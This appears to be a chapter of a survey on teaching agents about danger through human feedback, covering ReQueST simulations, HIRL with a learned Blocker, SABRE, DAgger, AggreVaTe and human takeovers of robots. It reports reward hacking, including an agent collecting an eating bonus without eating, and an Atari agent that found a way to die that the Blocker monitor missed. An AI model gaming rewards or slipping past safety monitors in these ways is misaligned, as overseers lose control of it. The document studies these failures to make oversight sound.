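The search for high reward is a check against *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high score without doing what its user wanted. In a navigation experiment, the first demonstrations all moved up and to the right towards a goal, and the reward model wrongly predicted even higher reward beyond it. An agent deployed with that model would have driven past the goal. The search produced queries in the upper right corner of the map, and the error went away once the user had labelled them neutral.

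λ decides how far these videos may depart from what the simulator predicts. At λ = 0, the search can put the hospital robot at the bottom of a stairwell without showing how it got there. This is a quick way to learn that the bottom of the stairwell is bad, but in a more complicated environment the user may not be able to make sense of the pictures. At the other extreme, which Reddy and colleagues write as λ = ∞, the search chooses only a starting state and a list of actions, and the simulator fills in the rest. The video then shows a future that the simulator considers possible, which may leave out the most informative cases.

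### A trap in the far corner

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST in three domains, with three random seeds in each. A program that knew the right answers simulated the users and supplied the labels. The simplest domain was recognising handwritten digits. The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4, although the image generator had learned from all ten.

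In the navigation domain, the agent was a point moving around a square with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. During training it started at the lower left, so it reached the goal without going near the trap. In the test it started at the upper right and had to get around the trap. Two baseline methods asked the user only about real trajectories from the training environment, generated either at random or by a policy that maximised the current reward model. Neither learned that the trap existed, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. A chart in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) shows that the agent's success rate at reaching the goal varied between about 60 and 80 per cent.

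This result is weaker than it sounds. The agent didn't have to learn a simulator, because the rules of movement were already written into the program. Each query was a single transition from the starting point to any other point on the map, although the real agent could move only a hundredth of the square's width per step. This made it easy to ask about the trap with λ = 0. Reddy and colleagues say they built the task as a sanity check in which λ = 0 should do best and λ = ∞ should fail. When they tested the digit and navigation agents in the unchanged training environment, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse. Imagined behaviour helps when the danger is somewhere the agent hasn't been and the simulator can depict it.

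Car Racing is better evidence. Its states are images, the simulator was learned, each query lasted 50 steps, and training and testing used the same starting conditions. ReQueST still beat both baselines, because their queries rarely showed the car leaving the road. λ = ∞ worked best here, while an intermediate value worked best for the digits. Even with λ = ∞, the search produced videos that made no sense until the researchers started each one from a real recorded state. Removing the search for low reward hurt performance most, and showing random rollouts from the simulator worked much worse than searching for informative ones.

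### Somebody still has to explore

Reddy and colleagues point out that, while their agent learns what the user wants from labels, it only has to imagine visiting unsafe states. But the random policy that first collects recordings acts in the real world. A hospital robot that drove around at random could fall down the stairs before anyone had watched a video. The navigation experiment skipped this stage because the rules of movement were already written down, so its safety record is not evidence of how dangerous the stage is.

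The researchers have two replies. The first is that the same simulator can be used for any number of later tasks, so the early accidents can be averaged over all of them. If training the simulator dents the robot 20 times and the robot then learns 100 tasks, that is one dent for every five tasks. This argument is reasonable for minor damage like dents, but it fails for a catastrophe, because injuring a nurse is no less serious if the robot goes on to complete many deliveries safely.

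They also reply that designers can train the simulator on safe demonstrations by experts, or on records of past failures, instead of random behaviour. This removes the dangerous stage, but the simulator may then have no training data on the dangers it's supposed to show the user.

### Apples on a platform without walls

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) tested this second reply with paid contractors. The agent has a first-person view of a 3D arena and must eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off. In another, the reward depends on the distance between two red blocks, and touching the blocks counts as unsafe because the agent could push them apart to get a high reward without doing the task.

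Twenty contractors spent eight hours each steering through the arena, with instructions to explore as widely as possible without falling off or touching the blocks. Their exploration produced 15,000 trajectories and about 10 million frames for the simulator. Judging the simulated behaviour took ten more hours, about 6 per cent of the total human time. For each 50-step clip, a contractor drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at every moment. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and another 200 came from searches for behaviour with high or low predicted reward.

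On the platform without walls, ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than R2D2, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error. Even in the best case, R2D2 fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to. Every unsafe event during ReQueST's training was a contractor's mistake while exploring. More careful contractors might bring the number close to zero, but in a hospital each mistake would send a real robot over an edge.

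The safer agent was less competent, eating two of the three apples on average, while R2D2 ate all three and an agent that moved at random ate one. With the red blocks, the safer agent did better than R2D2, because R2D2 learned to push the blocks apart and barely did the task. The three labels used in the original ReQueST also worked badly in this world. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had almost nothing to learn from, and the resulting agent ate barely one apple per episode.

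Rahtz and colleagues then removed every trajectory that contained an unsafe state, retrained the simulator and collected new judgements, but the agent's safety hardly changed. This is probably the study's most encouraging result, because it suggests that an agent can learn to avoid a fall even when its simulator's training data contains none. The method worked because the edge is visible before the agent reaches it, and contractors gave the lowest score as soon as the agent got close. Some dangers come without such a warning. In an example from Rahtz and colleagues, a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, and nothing goes wrong until the gripper opens. They suggest practising with plastic cups and hoping that the simulator generalises.

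The agent still had many problems. Apples appeared and disappeared in the simulator, and long rollouts sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. Because the contractors' scores rewarded being near an apple rather than eating it, the designers added a programmed bonus for eating. They triggered the bonus when a high score suddenly dropped, as it would when an eaten apple disappeared. The agent sometimes collected it without eating, by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away. Planning one episode, about 15 seconds of play, took about 15 minutes on 50 machines.

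The instructions also told contractors to draw a zero when a clip was too blurry to follow, the same score as for looking at a wall. An agent that compares possible futures would then prefer a future too blurry to judge over one that shows it near the edge. That may be acceptable in a task involving apples, but in a hospital a negative score for unclear clips would be safer.

ReQueST is appealing because a designer could check the finished agent in simulation before deploying it. Rahtz and colleagues say their simulators weren't good enough for this because the simulations didn't stay coherent for a whole episode or closely match the real environment. Instead, they chose the reward model's settings by measuring how well the agent did in the environment that stood in for reality. They acknowledge that this method can't be used where a failed trial is dangerous.

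### Fifty steps at one per cent

A simulator can be accurate at every step and still be badly wrong about a whole trip. Suppose that, in every state, the probability it gives to any set of next states is within 0.01 of the truth. We can then imagine the simulator and the real world running side by side, with at least a 0.99 chance of staying together at each step if they have matched so far. The chance that they match for all 50 steps is at least 0.99^50, or about 0.605. A 50-step rollout can therefore differ from reality with a probability of up to

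1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39.

The simulated chance of a fall during the trip can be wrong by the same amount. A porter might see no slips in any of the rollouts, while the real robot would slip on 39 per cent of its trips. For 100 steps, the planning horizon that Rahtz and colleagues used, the limit on this error is 63 per cent.

In the earlier ramp example, going up was worthwhile for the robot only if the chance of disaster was below about 0.9 per cent. A 50-step simulation would need an error per step below about 0.018 per cent to stay within 0.9 percentage points of the truth. Even then, a simulation with no falls would only just support taking the ramp.

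These are worst cases. Many errors are harmless, such as a slightly wrong shade of floor, and an agent that replans from its real position corrects some of them. But the calculation assumes that the limit of 0.01 holds even in states the recordings never covered. A simulator predicts each step from its own earlier predictions, so a small mistake can take it into states where it is much less accurate. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot policies inside a video simulator, describes the same problem in long rollouts.

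Planning can make the simulator's errors worse. The agent in the apple experiment compared 128 random sequences of actions and chose the one with the best predicted score. If each sequence had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting a very high score because of a simulator error, there would be a 72 per cent chance that at least one did, and the agent would probably choose it. A simulator that seems accurate on typical rollouts can therefore be unreliable on the one the agent picks.

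### Dangers that nobody recorded

Errors about rare dangers are particularly hard to catch, because they barely affect the simulator's average accuracy. Suppose one in every 1,000 recorded transitions takes place on a wet ramp, and the simulator treats every wet ramp as dry. It is wrong about only 0.1 per cent of transitions, but they are the ones that could destroy the robot. If the recordings contain no wet ramps, a test on recordings held back from training won't reveal the error.

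The porter can't correct this by labelling videos, because the labels only teach the reward model which outcomes are bad. With λ = 0, ReQueST might show the robot lying in the stairwell, and the porter would label that unsafe. But if the simulator predicts that the wet ramp leads safely to the top, the robot will take the ramp anyway.

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) deals with the two kinds of ignorance separately. Its method asks a person to compare pairs of simulated trajectories. It is optimistic about rewards, so it seeks out behaviour that the person might like. It is also pessimistic about transitions, so it avoids behaviour whose consequences the recordings don't show. The hospital robot would ask about many routes through familiar corridors, but none that use the ramp. It would stay out of the stairwell, but it would never find out whether the ramp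 was a shortcut.

Other methods reduce the agent's reliance on the simulator while it acts. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) lets the agent switch between planning with the simulator and following a policy directly. *When World Models Lie* (2026) estimates the simulator's prediction errors while the robot is running and adjusts a safety filter accordingly. This made robots safer than existing methods did, in simulation and on real hardware, but it offers no formal guarantee. The robot may also need to see a prediction fail before it becomes more careful, which could work if a floor gradually becomes slippery but may be too late if the robot is at the top of the stairs.

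### One verdict for a whole trip

Labelling every transition is tedious, and the porter may know that a trip went wrong without being able to say which step made it unacceptable. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) presents a method that learns from a single verdict on a whole trajectory, or on the part up to some checkpoint. It assumes that a trip can't become acceptable again once it has gone wrong, which fits a catastrophe well. If the porter accepts the first 20 steps but rejects the first 40, the violation must have happened between steps 21 and 40.

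After each step, a neural network estimates the probability that the trip is still acceptable. This probability starts at 1, and every step multiplies it by a factor between 0 and 1. If the estimate is 0.98 after nine steps and 0.49 after ten, the tenth step has a factor of 0.5 and is probably the problem. The network learns which steps tend to appear only in rejected trips by comparing many accepted and rejected ones.

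TraCeS then turns each factor into a cost by taking its negative logarithm, so the tenth step has a cost of about 0.69. An ordinary learning algorithm can maximise reward while keeping the average cost of a trip under a limit. Low and colleagues wanted at least 90 per cent of trips to be acceptable, which gives a limit of −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. If the network's estimates are right, a policy that stays within the limit meets the target, because the conversion is conservative. But a 90 per cent target allows one bad trip in ten, so the owner of the hospital robot would need a much stricter target.

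TraCeS was tested on 12 simulated control tasks, where a program judged the trajectories using a hidden measure of cost. On all eight tasks in the main comparison, TraCeS kept the average cost within the hidden limit, using about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled trajectories. A simpler method with the same information used 6,000 or 12,000 and exceeded the limit on five of the eight. In a small study with human feedback, TraCeS used 100 labelled trajectories per run and kept a running robot upright more often than two rival methods did.

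That makes whole-trip verdicts practical feedback, but it doesn't make the learning safe. The policy in TraCeS collects its trajectories in the environment itself, so the rejected trips have already happened by the time anyone judges them. A porter could judge simulated trips instead, but the verdicts would be only as good as the simulator. At one minute per trip, 4,000 verdicts would also take about 67 hours.

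### Letting the user drive the simulator

ReQueST users have to wait while a computer searches for the next video. DROPJ, introduced in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), avoids this search by letting the user play inside the learned simulator for a few minutes. The user drives with the arrow keys and deliberately crashes or leaves the road, which does no harm in the simulator. DROPJ then cuts the session into short clips and shows them in pairs. The user says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which one is better.

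The reason for a preference affects how strongly the reward model learns from it. With typical settings, a clip that wins because the other was unsafe gets a target of 1, so the reward model should always prefer it. A clip that wins for another reason, such as speed, gets a target of 0.75. Fitting the 0.75 target exactly would make the difference between the two clips' total scores ln 3, or about 1.1, whereas a target of 1 keeps increasing the difference for as long as training continues. Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that this puts safety ahead of performance. Their proof shows that safety judgements affect the reward model more strongly during training, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will never trade safety for speed.

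In a harder version of Car Racing, users could also rank the dangers, for example by rating a collision worse than a pothole and a pothole worse than grass. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) presents a method that instead learns from preferences that mix several unstated aims, on the grounds that real judgements usually do. Asking for reasons takes more effort, but it lets the user say directly which danger matters most.

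Kazantzidis and colleagues ran their experiments with real users. Letting people generate the clips greatly reduced computation during training and sometimes improved the agent's performance. Preferences worked better than other kinds of feedback. When people also gave reasons, the agent could become significantly safer, though it sometimes performed worse or became less safe in another respect. This is good evidence that people can teach an agent about danger inside a learned simulator, at least in a video game where the agent drives a car seen from above.

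Building the simulator still takes the most resources. The one for the harder racing game took 42 hours to train on a computing cluster. V-JEPA 2, a much more general model that Kazantzidis and colleagues cite as the state of the art, was trained on over a million hours of video and still needed robot data. *SafeDojo* reports that training inside a video simulator can make robot policies more successful and less likely to collide, without damaging anything in real trials. It keeps the task reward separate from the measure of unsafe behaviour, so the policy has to improve at the task while limiting the risk.

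More data helps only if it contains the relevant events. Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend that recordings include past failures or staged ones, such as a vehicle rolling gently into foam barriers. Where a real failure would be catastrophic, they treat the states just before it as unsafe and record those instead. A hospital could wet a ramp, put foam at the bottom and let the robot slide, but only if someone had already recognised water as a hazard.

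## What is gained when a human supervises or takes over a real run?

Supervising a real run avoids the simulator's errors. A porter who walks beside the robot can see that a ramp is wet, even if nobody has ever recorded a wet ramp. But the robot can now cause real harm, so the porter has to act before it does anything irreparable, and has to stay as long as that remains possible.

The most direct arrangement is human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL), in which an overseer checks every action until a trained system can take over. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2018), the overseer replaces each catastrophic action with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the reward. The agent never carries out the catastrophic action, but its learning algorithm treats the attempt as if it had gone badly.

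A classifier called the *Blocker* learns to predict which actions the overseer would have blocked, then takes over permanently. To keep it from missing dangers, the designers first set it to block almost anything doubtful, then relax the setting until the agent has enough freedom to learn its task.

Saunders and colleagues count an action as catastrophic if the overseer would not accept it under any circumstances, even while the agent is still learning. For example, a car that is learning may drive slowly but may not hit a pedestrian. The overseer's decisions define which actions are catastrophic, so nobody has to write a formula for them.

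### Pong, Space Invaders and Road Runner

The researchers tried HIRL on three Atari games. Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose an outcome in each game to treat as catastrophic. Two of the researchers oversaw the first 4.5 hours of training, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up. The Blocker then took over from them for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

| Game | Outcome treated as a catastrophe | Without oversight | With HIRL |
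|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own barriers | More than 10,000 | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | More than 10,000, or 0.005 per frame | 0.0001 per frame |

An overseer could prevent all of these at the last moment. In Pong, the overseer can turn the paddle back just before it enters the forbidden zone. Losing a point is harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier and only someone who understood the game well could block it. A porter can stop the robot at the foot of a wet ramp, but once it is halfway up and sliding, there may be no safe action left to substitute.

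The penalty alone did not keep the agents safe. Agents that still received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but that nobody blocked, caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but they never stopped causing them. In Pong, this happened because the agents forgot what they had learned. An agent that avoids the forbidden zone gets no new examples of what happens there, and later training gradually overwrites what it learned. A normally trained agent still tried to enter the zone about once in 83 games. When the researchers turned learning off and had the agent always pick its most probable action, the attempts stopped. The Blocker therefore has to stay in place during training, even after the agent seems to have learned to avoid the zone.

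The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it hadn't been trained with. It even stopped every attempt to enter the forbidden zone by an agent that had previously earned rewards for going there.

Oversight was less successful in Road Runner, where the player is a bird that collects seed while a coyote chases it. If the bird dies at exactly the right moment, it repeats part of Level 1, where an agent can earn more points than on Level 2. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The agent had started using a method the Blocker didn't prevent, which was to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote.

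The agent found this attack by exploring at random until it died in a way the Blocker didn't recognise, and the extra points reinforced the behaviour. A Blocker can therefore score very well on the overseer's examples and still fail badly later, because an agent that is rewarded for a forbidden action keeps searching for cases the Blocker gets wrong.

The researchers looked through the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels, and retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The new rate is a fiftieth of the rate without oversight, but a run of 10 million frames would still contain about 1,000 deaths.

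### A safer agent takes longer to supervise

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's working time as

C = t × N,

where t is the time a person needs to judge one observation and N is the number of observations to label. The Blocker needs examples of catastrophic actions, and the overseer has to sit through all the safe ones in between. If one observation in ρ is catastrophic and the Blocker needs K catastrophic examples, then N = ρ × K and

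C = t × ρ × K.

In Pong, each observation took 0.8 seconds, one in 166 was catastrophic, and 120 catastrophic examples were enough. Collecting that many therefore takes 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The total was this small only because the agent kept trying to do the forbidden thing. After about 200,000 frames it had mostly learned not to, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already this careful, collecting the same 120 examples to teach a classifier that the bottom of the screen is off limits would have taken 9.6 million seconds. This is about 110 days without a break, or most of a year in eight-hour shifts. By the same calculation, a hospital robot that proposes something catastrophic once in a million decisions would need more than three years of continuous supervision.

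Dangers that the agent reaches late have the same effect. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent of that period might have needed 100 million frames to find every room with a ledge it could fall off. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a human would have to oversee the agent for a year or more, and they conclude that their version of HIRL would not scale even to other Atari games.

Designers can reduce ρ by placing the agent near danger more often. In Space Invaders, the agent responded to its first penalties by staying at the left edge of the screen, so it rarely threatened the other barriers. The researchers started some games with the agent in the middle or on the right, and collected enough examples in about four hours instead of an estimated 70. The hospital could send its robot to one stairwell after another. The porter would collect examples much faster, but might react too late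 on any of these approaches.

Handing over to a Blocker saves a lot of labour. In Space Invaders, the overseers labelled about 40,000 frames in four hours, and the agent trained for 5 million frames. At that rate, a person would have needed 500 hours to supervise all of the training. The published abstract gives 125 hours, but 125 appears to be the number of four-hour sessions.

### Labels between trips

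HIRL needs someone who can react in real time. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) lets the person answer between episodes instead. Its algorithm, SABRE, sends a state and an action to an oracle, which replies only "safe" or "unsafe". SABRE can make any number of these queries, but only about states the agent has already seen.

SABRE starts with a set of candidate rules, one of which must be correct. For the hospital robot, suppose every candidate has the form "a ramp is safe if its slope is below some limit", and the robot doesn't know the limit. The porter has approved a 4-degree ramp and rejected a 12-degree one, so the remaining rules are those with a limit between the two. They all classify a 3-degree ramp as safe, but only some of them classify an 8-degree ramp as safe. The *region of disagreement* is the set of states where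 the remaining rules disagree about some action.

The algorithm then works as follows.

1. It allows only policies that every remaining rule calls safe, plus one fallback policy.
2. It gives the robot an artificial reward for reaching the region of disagreement, and an ordinary learning algorithm finds an allowed policy that does this well. The robot drives to the foot of the 8-degree ramp but doesn't go up.
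3. After a batch of trips, the oracle labels the disputed actions in the states the robot saw, and SABRE discards every rule that contradicts an answer.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat several times. SABRE then expands the set of allowed policies and starts again. If the porter has approved the 8-degree ramp, the robot can now use it and may find new ramps at the top.
5. After as many of these rounds as a trip has steps, SABRE optimises the real reward among the policies it now knows to be safe.

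Bennett and colleagues considered a simpler robot that just makes its deliveries and asks whenever it reaches a disputed ramp. It is hard to prove how quickly such a robot would learn, because its deliveries might seldom take it anywhere informative.

The safety guarantee is unusually strong. If the assumptions hold, SABRE never takes an unsafe action during training or afterwards, and this is certain rather than merely probable. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy also comes within ε of the best safe policy. Leaving out constants and minor logarithmic factors, the number of labels is at most about

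A × H² × log(1/ε) × log(1/δ) × D,

where A is the number of actions, H is the number of steps in a trip and D measures the difficulty of the problem. D grows with the flexibility of the candidate rules, with the number of policies it takes to cover everywhere a safe robot could go, and with how widely rules can disagree when they are all nearly right. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 only triples the number of labels.

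The robot has much more work to do. One part of the bound on the number of trips grows as H⁴/ε, so it rises a hundredfold when ε shrinks by a factor of 100. Adding the trips made by a standard learning algorithm gives a bound proportional to H⁸S⁴/ε² for an environment with S states. For 10 steps and 20 states, H⁸S⁴ alone is 16 trillion. In practice, far fewer trips can be enough. Bennett and colleagues ran SABRE on a small artificial task with 5 steps, 4 actions and 21 hidden states. Within 7,000 episodes it reached a near-optimal policy without taking any unsafe actions, and it asked for labels on only about 0.2 per cent of the state-action pairs it encountered.

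However, the assumptions are demanding. The designers need a fallback policy that is safe to start wherever the robot is. The oracle can't make mistakes, because one wrong "safe" for an 11-degree ramp would also approve every gentler ramp. The correct rule must also be among the candidates. If the real danger is water, a robot that considers only slopes will drive up a wet 3-degree ramp without asking, because all its rules agree that the ramp is safe. Bennett and colleagues call this dependence a major limitation.

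### Learning from the learner's own mistakes

A porter who can do more than say yes or no might show the robot how to drive. We can record the porter's driving and train a policy to copy it, but the recordings contain only places where a competent driver goes. After a mistake, the robot may be somewhere the porter never went, where it is more likely to make another.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse a copy can do than its mentor. Suppose a trip has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and the copy disagrees with its mentor with probability ε in the states the mentor visits. The copy's total loss can then exceed the mentor's by up to T²ε, because there are T chances to make a first mistake and each can spoil up to T steps. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1 per cent,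 the excess can reach 10.

With DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", a mentor teaches a learner how to get out of the situations it actually gets into. The learner drives, and the mentor says what they would have done in each state it reached. The designers add these answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and repeat.

One of their experiments, on Super Mario Bros., shows why this matters. The mentor, a planning program, always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. A policy trained only on the mentor's play often got stuck against an obstacle, because it had never seen what to do there. With DAgger, the learner got stuck in the early rounds, but the mentor showed it what to do in those positions, and it learned to jump free.

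If the policy DAgger produces disagrees with the mentor with probability ε in the states it visits itself, its excess cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the trip if the mentor acts from then on. In the example with 100 steps, the bound falls from 10 to 0.2 if u is 2. This improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable. If a wrong action sends the robot down a stairwell, even the mentor can't rescue the trip, so u can be as large as 100 and the bound is back at 10.

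The guarantee also doesn't cover accidents during training. Ross and colleagues had a human teach a program to steer in Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A program trained simply to copy the human did not improve with more data. After 15 training rounds of about one lap each, DAgger produced a driver that never fell off. Its earlier versions did fall, and the game put the kart back in the middle of the track each time, which would not happen to a robot that fell down a hospital stairwell.

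A later variant, HG-DAgger, lets the human decide when to take control. *OHP-RL* (2026) describes this as an improvement because it reduces the expert's work and collects corrections where they matter most. Choosing when to take over also gives the porter a chance to prevent the fall, if the porter sees it coming.

### Letting the mentor finish the trip

DAgger counts every disagreement with the mentor as one mistake, whether the robot has taken a wrong turn into a laundry room or driven off an edge. Ross and Bagnell (2014) point out in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* that a method that only rewards agreement might learn to drive a car off a cliff. Once the car has left the cliff, the expert can only hold the wheel straight, which is very easy to copy.

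Their algorithm, AggreVaTe, measures what an action leads to. It picks a random step t, lets the learner drive until then, has it take one exploratory action and gives control to the mentor for the rest of the trip. The observed cost from step t onwards is an estimate of the *cost-to-go*:

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + the expected cost of the remaining steps if the mentor takes them.

C(s, a) is the immediate cost of taking action a in state s. AggreVaTe trains the learner to choose actions with a low cost-to-go.

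Suppose the hospital robot reaches a junction with six steps left, and the porter will take over after its next action. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1 until the robot makes its delivery and none afterwards, but a step spent lying in the stairwell carries a penalty of 1. If the robot enters the long corridor, it delivers on the fifth step, for a total penalty of 0.5. If it turns into the laundry room, the porter steers it back out and it delivers on the sixth step, for a total of 0.6. If it takes the ramp, it usually delivers on the second step, for a total of 0.2, but one time in ten it slips at once and lies in the stairwell for all six steps, for a total of 6. The average penalty for taking the ramp is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 6 = 0.78.

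| First action | Cost-to-go | Excess over the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Long corridor | 0.50 | 0 |
| Laundry room | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Ramp | 0.78 | 0.28 |

With enough of these rollouts, the robot learns that the corridor is best and that choosing the ramp is nearly three times as bad a mistake as choosing the laundry room. But nine in ten ramp rollouts have a cost of 0.2, so a single one will probably make the ramp look like the best choice. The robot also learns about the cost of 6 only by falling, and a hundred ramp rollouts would involve about ten falls.

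Asking for this kind of rollout means performing the doubtful action. Ross and Bagnell don't count the harm, because they care only about the final policy and "not the cost of explored actions along the way". That is reasonable in a simulator, or where the mentor can recover from whatever the learner tries. In a real hospital, the designers would have to know in advance which actions the porter couldn't undo, and exclude them.

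A very skilled mentor creates a different problem, because the mentor's skill can make a route look safer than it is for the robot. Suppose the porter can always catch a slipping robot, so that a slip costs only 0.6. The ramp's cost-to-go is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24, and AggreVaTe recommends the ramp. But the robot will eventually drive alone, and if it can't catch itself, the true cost is still 0.78. Ross and Bagnell give a similar example in which an expert drives quickly along a narrow road between two cliffs. No policy available to the learner can manage that road, but the expert's costs make it look better than the long way round, so the learner may take it and fall.

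Their guarantee is that, with unlimited data, the learner's total cost approaches at most the mentor's cost plus T times an error term. The error term is the average excess cost-to-go, per step, of the best policy the learner could represent. It stays large if the learner cannot represent a policy that does what the mentor does.

AggreVaTe also uses a lot of the mentor's time, because each trip yields only one measurement, while DAgger gets a label for every step. For trips of 100 steps, collecting 1,000 data points takes 10 trips with DAgger and 1,000 with AggreVaTe. Ross and Bagnell suggest using DAgger first to get a reasonable policy, then refining it with fewer AggreVaTe rollouts.

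### Which harms remain

| Method | What the person does | What the agent learns | Harm that can still occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIRL | Watches every step and replaces catastrophic actions, until the Blocker takes over | The task, with a classifier standing guard | Dangers the overseer can't stop in time or the Blocker misses |
| SABRE | Labels disputed actions between trips | Which actions are safe, and a good policy within those limits | Dangers that none of the candidate rules describe, or that the oracle mislabels |
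| DAgger | Gives the right action for each state the learner reached | To act like the mentor | Anything the learner does while it is driving |
| AggreVaTe | Finishes the trip after one exploratory action | What each action costs if the mentor takes over | Anything the learner does, including the exploratory action |

In theory, SABRE looks best for the hospital, since nobody has to walk beside the robot and it never tries a ramp to find out whether it is safe. HIRL assumes much less, because the porter only has to recognise danger and the designers don't have to guess what form it will take. A careful hospital would probably start with HIRL and keep the porter supervising for longer than the Blocker's test results seemed to require. DAgger and AggreVaTe teach more than the other two, but neither protects the robot while it learns, so they belong in a simulator or somewhere a fall would do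 little damage.

### Takeovers in recent robot training

In much recent work, a person watches a real robot learn and takes the controls when needed. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used an influential system called HIL-SERL to teach robot arms to flip objects in a pan, assemble a timing belt and whip a block out of a Jenga tower. Each task took 1 to 2.5 hours of real training, and success rates were nearly perfect on almost all tasks. On average, the system's success rate was about twice that of imitation learning with the same amount of human data. Human corrections mattered most on tasks that were hard to learn from scratch.

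But Luo and colleagues relied mainly on a low-level controller, not the person, to prevent damage. They designed it to be safe even when the learning algorithm moved the arm at random. *UniIntervene* (2026) concludes from its experiments that the biggest problem in this kind of training is slow, unproductive exploration, not catastrophic failure. That is plausible for an arm at a workbench, but we can infer little from it about a robot near a staircase.

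In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote-controlled robots supervised a simulated one on three tasks. They tended to step in when it stopped making progress. Their corrections were estimated to turn out better than the robot's own choices in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of cases. These were not emergencies, and people may be better at spotting a stairwell than at guiding a gripper, but the result is a reason not to treat every takeover as a demonstration of the right action. *Q-OIL* therefore uses the corrections as soft guidance.

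Even a clumsy takeover shows that the person wanted the robot to stop what it was doing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, train a driving policy on that signal, with no other reward. Their method, H-DSAC, pushes the value of the human's action towards 1 and the value of the action it replaced towards −1. It then passes these values back to earlier moments when nobody intervened. With a discount of 0.99 per step, and ignoring a bonus for varied behaviour, an action that leads to a rejected one ten steps later gets a value of about −0.9. The car can therefore learn to avoid actions that would later make the driver take over.

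Li and colleagues report that human takeovers let a real unmanned ground vehicle learn to drive in a practical amount of time, with frequent takeovers early in training and fewer as the policy improved. But the method can't learn about a danger that the supervisor never notices.

According to *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), driving models that learn only from what happens after a takeover have thin safety margins. The car is already in trouble by then, so the data contain examples of recovering from danger rather than avoiding it. The paper's proposed method, TakeVLA, also trains on the moments before the takeover.

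Taking control of a moving machine can be dangerous. In *PAKT* (2026), the operator holds down a button that pauses the policy, and the controller resets the arm's target to its current position so that the arm doesn't jump. This makes the handover smoother but gives no formal guarantee about the maximum force the arm might exert. *ROVE* (2026), which studies humanoid robots, cites evidence that a mismatch at the moment of takeover can cause abrupt movements and worse performance afterwards. It treats human corrections on such complicated machines as mixed in quality.

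Supervision can also make results look better than they are, because a robot may appear to succeed when a person rescued it. To avoid this, *GAINS* (2026) counts any real-world test episode with a human intervention as a failure. In some experiments it also reports the total number of safety violations during training, which matters more to anyone deciding whether to let a robot learn near people.

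The person's time remains the bottleneck. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that fatigue, slow reactions and high costs limit how long and how widely anyone can train robots this way, so they automate the corrections. *UniIntervene* trains a model to detect when the robot is stuck and guide it back towards situations that worked out well in past interventions, which substantially reduced human interventions and raised success rates. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the expert that takes over is a second driving policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, so this approach needs a setting where the expert can crash while it learns.

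A learned supervisor can miss a situation unlike its training examples, as the Blocker did in Road Runner. *UniIntervene++* (2026) lets its model decide when to step in, what to do and when to hand control back, but keeps a human ready to take over for safety. That person will have less to do than the overseers in HIRL, but must still be paying attention when the model misses something.

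## How does an agent recognise that it should ask?

A hospital can't spare a porter to walk beside every robot, so the robot has to call one when it needs help. It may do harm if it carries on when it should have asked, and it wastes the porter's time if it asks when it would have managed alone.

Most asking rules calculate a number that is meant to rise with the risk of a mistake, and the agent asks when this number passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more dangers but produces more needless queries. Suppose the robot meets 1,000 doubtful situations, of which 20 are dangerous, and each query costs 2. An imaginary alarm that scores each situation from 0 to 1 might perform like this:

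| Robot asks when the score is above | Dangers missed | Needless queries | All queries | Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 | Total cost if a miss costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 0 | 980 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 390 | 409 | 1,818 | 868 |
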